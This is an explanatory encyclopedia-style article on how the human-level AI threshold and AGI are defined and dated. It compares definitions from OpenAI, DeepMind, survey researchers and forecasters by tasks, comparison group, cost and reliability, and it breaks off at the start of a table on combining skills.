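# The human-level threshold: defining and dating the point at which AI matches human abilities

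## How the present and near future of AI are told apart

The human-level threshold is the point at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches capability parity, meaning that it performs as well as humans on a stated set of tasks. Computer scientists were predicting something similar in the 1950s. Forecasters now try to date the threshold, and contracts, laws and companies' safety rules refer to it under various names. Many writers also use it to separate existing AI from a different sort of future.

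People usually talk about "present AI", "near-term risks" and "the future of AI" without defining where one ends and the next begins. A promise to deal with near-term risks might cover only the chatbots now on sale, or every system short of one that could replace its own designers. Nobody can hold the speaker to the promise without knowing which systems it covers.

The near future of AI is commonly defined either as a set number of years, such as the next five, or as the time until AI reaches a set level of ability, such as matching humans.

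### Boundaries by date

Dates are easier to use. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his analysis of AI's impact to the next ten years, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind long-range predictions about AI. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a longer period in 2016, when he suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Because it is clear when such a period ends, a ministry can budget for it, and forecasts can be checked on a date known in advance.

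A near future defined as a fixed number of years is not tied to what machines can do. If AI changes a great deal within the decade, one "near future" covers two very different situations, and if AI changes little, it ends at a point when nothing in particular happens. The end date also moves, so a five-year near future defined in 2020 ended in 2025, while one defined today runs to the end of 2031.

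The choice of a cut-off in years can also decide an argument in advance. Fisher and Severini divide the debate over AI into "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They list the proper time frame for predictions as one of three questions that divide the camps and that scientific proof cannot settle. A ten-year limit leaves out most of what a transformationalist wants to discuss. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni's 25-year cut-off by arguing that an event further off than that can still deserve attention now.

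### Boundaries by ability

A boundary defined by ability separates AI that still needs people to do part of the work from AI that could take over any task in the set. That difference matters more to an employer or an army than the year in which AI crosses the boundary. The boundary also keeps its meaning whether progress speeds up or stalls, so a safety plan for AI below human level does not expire on a fixed date.

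If the near future is defined as the time before human-level AI, its length is unknown. A planner cannot tell whether to prepare for three years or for sixty, and expert forecasts are of limited help. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, that in one large survey the experts' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labor.

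A period defined as ending with an event can also end without people agreeing that it has. If AI has already passed the human-level threshold, the "future" has begun, and any duty that was to start then is already due. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that large language models (the programs behind chatbots) already embody general intelligence, and sets it beside several arguments that current methods can never get there. Two informed people can therefore apply what sounds like the same rule on the same day and disagree about which period they are in, which would not happen if the periods were divided by a calendar date.

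*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) compared the definitions of AI that researchers use with those in policy documents. Researchers tended to define AI by ideal thinking or behavior, while policy documents tended to define it by human thinking or behavior. Definitions close to the technical workings of AI cover more of the technology already in use, whereas those that stress human likeness best fit hypothetical future systems. The paper warned that regulators who start from human likeness would neglect the harms of systems that companies had already deployed. This concern has lost some of its force since 2019, because people now describe products they use every day as "human-like". It still applies to the many systems that nobody would compare with a person, such as a program that scores loan applications, because a law that takes effect only at human level would never cover them.

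### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Researchers on the social effects of AI distinguish "near-term" from "long-term", but they don't always mean the same thing by these terms. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from the literature and found that they draw the distinction along four different dimensions.

*Capabilities* concern how advanced the AI is. In his 2017 guide to working in AI policy, Miles Brundage calls an issue long-term if it arises only, or to a much greater extent, "when AI is much more advanced than it is today".

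*Impacts* concern when AI's effects reach society. Brundage defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", but he defines the long term by what AI can do, so no single boundary separates the two.

*Certainty* concerns how well people understand an issue. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describe near-term challenges as having "fairly clear players and parameters" and longer-term ones as "less certain".

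*Extremity* concerns scale. Edward Parson and colleagues, for instance, associate the long term with the existential risks of extreme advances in AI.

Capability, impact, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree, and the same application can be near-term by one and long-term by another. A data-hungry application that is on the market now is near-term by capability, but it may change what people expect of privacy for generations, which makes it long-term by impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that research has neglected questions of this kind because they fit neither label, and they focus most of their own work on them. They see certainty and extremity as motives rather than measures of time. In their view, some researchers choose problems that they can understand well and others choose problems that could be enormous, but the terms "near" and "long" make this look like a disagreement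 about timing.

Disagreements about priorities have been confused with disagreements about timing. Etzioni's 2016 article attacked the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Its target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides differed mostly over how important and tractable work on the problem was at the time.

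In this scheme, the human-level threshold is defined by capabilities alone. Someone who knew only that an AI system had reached it would not know how soon the effects would follow, how large they would be, or how sure to be about them.

### Presentists, futurists and the medium term

The same two terms also describe two camps of people. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls them "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI later on.

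Baum traces the futurists to the field's early days, when researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level soon. The presentists emerged after those hopes were disappointed and most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular jobs. Talk of general intelligence became a little embarrassing, and Nils Nilsson, a historian of the field, described researchers who were afraid to "risk losing our respectability". The dispute resumed in the 2010s, when AI improved quickly and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew wide attention to AI's more distant future. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, called such fears a distraction from the discrimination that AI was already producing in courts and workplaces.

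Baum takes both camps seriously. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence and accept that the work will have little immediate use. Others start from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones, and conclude that a technology that might redirect civilization matters more than nearly everything else, even if the probability is low. Presentists distrust speculation that nobody can test. Baum notes the irony that the principle of equality leads some people to fight racial bias in today's software and others to pass over it in favor of the distant future.

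Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, set out to define the period between the near and long term, which both camps had ignored. He lists six ways to separate near-, medium- and long-term AI: chronology, feasibility, certainty, capability, impacts and urgency. He defines the near term and the long term by different criteria. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are building it along a clear path to deployment that needs no major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is whatever lies between.

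In 2020 he considered using large and transformative effects, instead of human-level AI, to mark the long term, but decided against it because current systems arguably had such effects already. That reason has held up, but human level now has the same problem, because current systems have arguably reached it too.

Baum admits that mixing the two measures has odd results. Some near-term AI may last a very long time. The United States plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, into the 2050s, and in 2016 parts of its nuclear forces still ran on eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. An algorithm added to the bomber today could still be in service in thirty years, and it would count as near-term AI throughout. Conversely, long-term AI may come soon if the earliest expert estimates are correct.

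The medium term can therefore be of almost any length. Baum imagines one that lasts 500 years, and suggests that presentists would then take no interest in its far end. The medium term disappears once developers have a clear path to a system of human-level intelligence, because that system is then both near-term by feasibility and long-term by capability. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopted Baum's definitions, allowed the categories to overlap, and defended the terms as useful if precisely defined. The near future in the ordinary sense, meaning the time until AI matches humans, covers both his near and medium terms.

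Baum's "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that there is an intermediate period that both futurists and presentists have reason to care about. It matters to futurists because what happens in it shapes the AI that follows, and to presentists because their own concerns continue into it. His example is autonomous weapons. A central question is whether they can distinguish soldiers from civilians, which he judged near-term AI unable to do and medium-term AI possibly able to do. He found strong support for the hypothesis in the case of governance institutions, since these tend to outlive the conditions of their founding (the permanent members of the UN Security Council are still those of 1945), but unclear support in the case of cooperation between rival AI projects.

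### Human-level AI, AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Four terms are in use for AI at or beyond the human-level threshold. People often use them interchangeably, but they have different histories and are not equivalent.

*Human-level AI* is the plainest term, and the idea is about as old as the field. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes a speech that Herbert Simon published with Allen Newell in 1958, which predicted that within a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years remained before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The phrase sets only a rough level, because it does not specify which adult or which abilities.

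*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is now the most common name. Its first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud was worried about arms races between fully automated militaries, and he used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He did not require these systems to be conscious.

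Gubrud's phrase went unnoticed, and others invented it again. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel asked friends for something less provocative, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. According to his *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the editors did not use the existing term "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the builders of current systems, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He was not wholly satisfied with the new term either, since no real intelligence is completely general and nobody has a very clear idea what intelligence is. In *Ben Goertzel on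 AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he remembered thinking that the name "lacked a certain pizazz".

The term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) comes from opinion polling. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided "AGI" and "singularity" because those terms would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups, and "human-level intelligence" because it tended to provoke resistance. They defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition is about jobs, which makes it much easier to check than a claim about minds. Later surveys kept the name but set a higher standard. In the survey behind the 2047 date above, HLMI means machines that outperform humans at every task.

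*Superintelligence* refers to a more distant stage of AI. In 1965, Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most people now use the definition from Bostrom's 2014 book, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI by comparison with a typical human, then asked experts how soon after HLMI machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. The gap between the two thresholds is large partly because they use different humans for comparison, so a machine could spend a long time above the typical worker and below the best one.

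AI might never stop at human level. Gubrud expected it to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", and he noted that even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably outdo people, since it would not tire and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. If AI does bypass human equivalence, no system would ever be exactly at human level, and AI would cross the threshold at different times for different tasks.

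### What a usable boundary needs

A plan or obligation that depends on AI reaching the human-level threshold needs a definition of the threshold, a way to measure it, and someone to decide whether AI has reached it.

Even a careful definition can be unclear because of a single word. One expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey could not say what a "typical human" was and had to be persuaded to answer. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have specified "most" as well, since "most professions" could mean the majority of professions or the ones in which most people work. A machine that could do the work of every kind of specialist but could not clean a building or drive a bus might qualify under the first reading but not the second.

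Measuring an ability means finding something observable to stand for it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that government planners use concrete triggers, which are conditions that set off a response when met. Their examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither example defines human-level intelligence, but an observer with the right access could check for both, which justifies some loss of generality.

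When people define the human-level threshold, they most often leave out who will judge whether AI has reached it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes among its collected definitions a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Because the test is what a system can earn, somebody has to judge its potential profits before it has earned them, and both companies have an interest in the answer. Sarma and colleagues want AI capabilities to be continually evaluated outside the leading laboratories, and they want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

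## What "matching humans" leaves open

Every claim that AI matches humans fits one general form. A system matches humans if, on at least a share *S* of the tasks in a set *T*, it does as well as the *Q*-th percentile of a comparison group *H*, at no more than *C* times the human cost and with reliability *R*. (Someone at the 90th percentile of a group does better than 90 percent of its members.) For example, a complete claim might be that a program does as well as the median tax adviser on 95 percent of the tasks that tax advisers do, costs no more, and makes serious mistakes no more often. An auditor could try to check that claim, whereas "AI has reached human level" leaves all six values unspecified.

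Matching humans, in the sense used for the threshold, concerns only how well a system performs. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish human-level intelligence, or thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, or thinking by comparable processes. A system could have either without the other, and only human-level intelligence is relevant to the threshold.

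### How the main definitions fill in the form

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles it published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence, but writers on the subject still treat the Charter's wording as OpenAI's definition. The short version of Google DeepMind's definition, quoted in Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* (2026), is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

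DeepMind researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out a scale of AGI levels in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. On this scale, the level closest to most people's idea of AGI is "Competent AGI", at which a system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

The research organisation AI Impacts sets a stricter standard for HLMI than Müller and Bostrom, whose benchmark was a typical human. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the survey behind the 2047 date, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what firms adopt.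 The wording dates from a 2016 survey, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) records.

The most fully specified definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. For the panel's 2026 question, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against 2025 performance, and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

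| Definition | Tasks (*T*) | Share (*S*) | People and level (*H*, *Q*) | Cost (*C*) | One system or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | Economically valuable work | "Most" | Better than "humans" | Not stated | "Systems" |
| Google DeepMind, short version | Cognitive tasks | "Most" | At least equal to "humans" | Not stated | Unclear |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | "Most" | At least the median of adults who have the skill | Not stated | One |
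| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | Human professions | "Most" | At least equal to a "typical human" | Not stated | One |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | All tasks, unless being human is the advantage | All | Better than "human workers" | Below human cost | "Machines" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's AGI | Economically useful non-physical tasks | 90% of them in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th percentile of professionals, as of 2025 | At most 5 times human cost | One |

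The table has no column for reliability because none of these definitions sets a figure for it.

Even LEAP's version is not fully settled. A footnote to the same post describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That wording raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best person alive and drops the cost limit. The question also depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, so in practice a majority of them decides when the conditions are met.

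### Cognitive and physical tasks

Early accounts of human-level machines included physical work. In 1970 Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". To pass the "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains why common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks. Computers could do difficult mathematics while robots struggled with laundry and doorknobs, and it became clear that the robots would go on struggling. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right,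 the line between cognitive and physical tasks reflects what machines happened to be bad at, and gives no reason to believe that cognitive and physical abilities are separate.

Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements because robots lag behind, but they concede that a system might need a body to acquire the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. If so, a system could not do some of the tasks in *T* without abilities that *T* excludes. The success of language models trained mostly on text suggests that cognitive tasks depend on having a body less than many researchers once supposed, but it does not rule out some dependence.

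The line is also hard to draw within actual jobs. LEAP's definition covers an architect's work, but presumably not the architect's visits to a building site. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" would ordinarily include plumbing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means it that way, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. If the phrase does include physical work, AI cannot reach OpenAI's threshold without capable robots; otherwise it could do so years earlier. The Charter is unclear about which reading is right.

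Limiting *T* to paid work also excludes some abilities that people associate with intelligence. Morris and colleagues point out that artistic creativity and emotional understanding, for example, may have no well-defined economic value.

### Shares of tasks and whole jobs

"Most" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent. Morris and colleagues don't choose a number. They expect the right share of tasks to be very high but short of 100 percent, because people also perform unevenly across tasks and still count as generally intelligent.

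Whether AI passes a threshold such as half of all jobs can depend on how the jobs are counted. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposes the Economic Turing Test, which an AI agent passes if it does a job without revealing what it is and the employer decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI" exists once AI passes for half of all jobs weighted by money, as Fletcher and Khan report. Weighting by money makes a surgeon's job count for several times as much as a cleaner's. Weighting by the number of workers would give more weight to retail and transport, and counting each occupation once would give marine biologists the same weight as truck drivers.

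LEAP's rule requires an AI to manage 90 percent of the tasks in each occupation, which is much stricter than requiring 90 percent of all tasks together. An AI that managed 97 percent of all office tasks but only 85 percent of those in patent law would fail.

Forecasts also differ depending on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI, which concerns tasks, and others about the "full automation of labor", which requires that for any occupation "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They note that an occupation seems to be either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly. Respondents nevertheless put the two events decades apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that people may have thought of physical work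 when asked about occupations and not when asked about tasks.

The two differ at any share below 100 percent. Suppose an accountant's job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI does nine of them better than nearly any accountant. The firm still needs a person for the tenth. One accountant could do the remaining work of ten, so if demand stayed the same, nine out of ten accountants would lose their jobs. AI could therefore reach LEAP's threshold, with enormous effects on employment, before fully automating any occupation.

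### The comparison group and the levels of AGI

Fletcher and Khan ask whom "humans" refers to in the companies' definitions. The word might mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over everyone, or many people working together.

Morris and colleagues propose a scale that rates a system separately on *performance*, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and *generality*, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

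| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
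| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A general system's level is the lowest performance it reaches across most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of the time at "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things. Separating performance from generality explains why Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion without anyone calling it AGI.

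This scale has six grades for performance but only two for generality, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality too, with one level for agents that can operate across most human cognitive domains. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include in the test, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required.

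From Level 2 upwards, "skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, they are people who are literate and fluent in English. This rule is sensible, because a comparison with people who cannot do the task at all is not very informative, but it is easy to forget. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, although their own rule requires a comparison with people who can draw. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts "Competent AGI" as its definition of AGI but describes it as median human level, without the word "skilled".

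Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), researchers at the same company, have since proposed a different comparison group in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They want to test AI on ten mental abilities, such as attention, memory and reasoning, against a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary education. This sample suits abilities that nearly everyone uses, such as attention and memory, but it would not suit specialised work. If only 1 percent of adults can practise a profession, a system as good as the worst practitioner beats the other 99 percent.

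The choice of group also determines which levels the other definitions correspond to. Morris and colleagues match the phrase "outperform humans" in OpenAI's Charter to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The Charter doesn't specify such a high standard, and the phrase could just as well mean better than the median worker, which is two levels lower.

### Cost, reliability, and one system or several

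Of the definitions in the table, only those of AI Impacts and LEAP limit cost. AI Impacts requires the machine to be cheaper than the worker, while LEAP allows it to cost up to five times as much, which few employers would pay unless the machine was faster or better. Morris and colleagues do not limit cost. They hold that a definition should concern what a system can do rather than whether anyone uses it, since law, ethics or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use. That is reasonable for law and ethics but less so for cost, because an employer can learn almost nothing about staffing from a demonstration that costs a million dollars per task.

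The general form has no letter for speed, though one could be added. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a coding bug in a minute is likely to be much more useful than one that takes six hours, and they recommend measuring speed across all the abilities they test.

Reliability is harder to handle than cost. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" in his definition of AGI, but gives no figure for reliability. Morris and colleagues also cite reliability when they reject the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They argue that a model's breadth does not count if it can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct. Burnell and colleagues add that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, particularly a complex one with several steps.

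Small differences in reliability compound over long jobs. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes completes a ten-step job about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it about 90 percent of the time. The two would look almost equally good on a test of single steps, even though only the second is reliable enough for the ten-step job.

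Definitions also differ over whether one system must do everything. The Charter and AI Impacts use plurals, "systems" and "machines". AI Impacts' "full automation of labor" could in principle be reached with a separate machine for each occupation, without any single general AI. LEAP's definition requires one commercial product to cover every office profession.

It is unclear what counts as one system, since a modern AI product may include a language model, a search tool, a program that runs code and other models it can call. Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole package, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and a test of the model alone would not reflect what users get. They admit that a model then appears more intelligent when it has a better harness (the software around it), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

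Whether AI matches humans also depends on how many people it is compared with. A company can run a thousand copies of a model, which could be compared with one employee or with a firm of a thousand people. *From AGI to ASI* avoids this problem for superintelligence by requiring a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Nobody has adopted an equally explicit rule for the human-level threshold.

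### A worked case

Suppose a single AI system does better than 95 percent of all adults on a typical task but better than only 40 percent of the people who do that task for a living, and costs eight times as much as those workers. It works without supervision and makes errors no more often than people of the same standing. These figures hold for most tasks, including physical ones.

The system meets OpenAI's definition, whatever its price, if "humans" means adults in general, because it outperforms almost all of them. It does not meet the definition if "humans" means the people who now do the work, because 60 percent of them are better at it. Google DeepMind's short definition has the same ambiguity.

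The system would qualify as a "Competent AGI" on a test made up mainly of everyday tasks, but not on one made up mainly of specialist tasks. Nearly every adult can write a letter of complaint, so the skilled adults are close to all adults, and the system easily beats their median. Only trained people can read a chest X-ray, so the skilled adults are mostly professionals, and the system falls short of their median.

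The system would do very well against the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose if its ranking carried over to their ten abilities. Only 5 percent of adults are better than the system. In a country where half of all adults have finished upper secondary school, that 5 percent can make up at most a tenth of those who finished, so the system would be at or above the 90th percentile of the sample.

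Whether a system meets Müller and Bostrom's definition can depend on what "typical" means. A system at the 40th percentile of each profession beats a typical adult at most professions, because a typical adult cannot practise them. Compared with a typical member of each profession, it fails if "typical" means the median but passes if "typical" covers the ordinary range, since an accountant at the 40th percentile is an ordinary accountant.

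Its cost alone rules it out under the AI Impacts definition. Under LEAP's definition, it fails on both skill and cost.

If the price fell by a factor of ten and nothing else changed, the system would cost four-fifths as much as a worker and still be slightly below average at the work. Many employers would use it, and the effects on wages could be large. The lower price is the change that matters most to an employer, but it doesn't affect whether the system meets any of the definitions. The system still falls short of LEAP's definition because it is far below the 90th percentile, and of the AI Impacts definition because most workers are better at the job. The results under the OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Müller and Bostrom definitions don't change either, because none of the three mentions price.

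Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, did something similar with a claim that people actually make, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing or how efficiently a system learns, and he could not judge it under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact results carry limited weight, but the definitions disagree because of their wording, and different scoring would be unlikely to change that.

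### Whether "human" is a fixed reference point

Some critics think no choice of *H* can fix the comparison with humans. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a definition for two reasons. First, it has no definite reference, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining abilities. Second, even if researchers agreed on a representative human, that person's intelligence would not be general, because human abilities fit the environment in which people grow up. People are poor at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and good at working out what a speaker means because they have had a lifetime of practice. Majumdar concludes that human level is a "sociological comparison" and not a definition.

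*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that calling human intelligence general is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the model of it. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) treats human abilities as a subset of what a truly general system could learn.

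This is a good objection to the word "general", but it does little to weaken the claim that an AI matches humans, because that claim does not require humans to be able to do everything. A hospital can test whether a program reads scans as well as its radiologists without deciding whether radiologists are general intelligences. *Human ≠ AGI* is consistent with this, since it classifies an AI limited to the domains and capacity of human expertise as human-level AI and reserves "AGI" for something wider.

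AI can be compared with humans even though people vary in ability. People also vary in height, yet "taller than the median Dutch woman" is a definite claim. But "human level" alone is unclear, because people vary and the phrase doesn't specify which people are meant. Naming the group and the percentile makes the claim definite.

Majumdar likewise treats AGI as a property that a system has only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that weights them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. One of his measures is the highest score θ that a system reaches with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random from the distribution. Setting 1 − δ to the share *S*, and replacing the single figure θ with the score of the *Q*-th percentile of *H* on each task, gives very nearly the general form above, with cost as part of the budget. He describes absolute claims of AGI as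 "not false but undefined" until somebody specifies these things, and a claim that AI matches humans must also specify the comparison group.

Naming the group still leaves difficulties, one of which is the mix of tasks. Majumdar proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. If it means moving a little weight from some tasks to others, only a system close to the required share of tasks is at risk, because a system that succeeds on 95 percent of tasks cannot drop below 92 percent when 3 percent of the weight moves. If it means replacing tasks with very similar ones, a system's score can fall a lot, because it may solve a problem and then fail a slight rewording of it. A parity claim is therefore safer if the system exceeds the required share by a margin and the test includes variants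 of each task.

Another difficulty is that human abilities change. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out in Scientific American that today's high-school students learn calculus, which would have been beyond people a few hundred years ago. LEAP deals with this by fixing human performance at its 2025 level. Otherwise, professionals using ever better AI tools would keep raising the standard that an AI on its own has to beat. But a fixed date may not suit every purpose. Morris and colleagues observe that people judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with a human driver in a car with modern safety features, since that is the realistic alternative.

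The human score also depends on which members of the group researchers recruit. On a test of whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) found that paid online workers were right about 69 percent of the time and local students about 81 percent. An AI that scored 75 percent would be above human level if compared with the workers and below it if compared with the students. Workers who described themselves as experts in English did no better than the rest, so a label such as "expert" does not guarantee an expert sample.

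Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, accept that claims of human level depend on which people are sampled, but want to keep humans as the reference. They therefore rate each test question by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly, on a logarithmic scale. In base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. They compare this scale to the metre, also a convention, which was originally derived from the distance between the North Pole and the equator.

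Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers estimate what share of people would answer each question correctly. They take published results from school tests and other studies and give a language model the question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who got it right. The model then estimates the share for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health. When the researchers used part of a tested population to predict the results for all of it, the best version's errors were small. That check covers only people who took the tests. The scale is also meant to cover billions who never did, and its accuracy for them depends on the language model's information about people who have rarely been studied.

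## Turning uneven abilities into one verdict

Testers can judge an AI at one skill once they have a comparison group and a percentile. They still need a way to judge an AI overall when it beats nearly everyone at one skill and loses to nearly everyone at another, as every leading system so far has done. In early 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, rated the best systems superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but worse than almost all humans at anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

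Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment on the "jagged technological frontier", in which AI help made management consultants much better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar. Because such failures are hard to foresee, a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other forms of jaggedness, such as a larger model doing worse than a smaller one or extra computation lowering accuracy.

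People are uneven too, but Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that someone who does well in one broad ability usually does well in others. An employer can therefore learn a good deal about a candidate in an hour. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that intuitions like the employer's fail badly for AI, which lacks some of the mental processes behind human performance. An AI that explains tax law well may be very bad at keeping a client's papers in order, so testers have to check each skill separately and then decide how to combine the results.

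### Rules for combining skills

Anyone who wants a single date for human-level AI has to choose a rule for combining skills. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has five skills, which reach human level in 2022, 2024, 2026, 2029 and 2036.

| Rule | AI is at human level when | Date |
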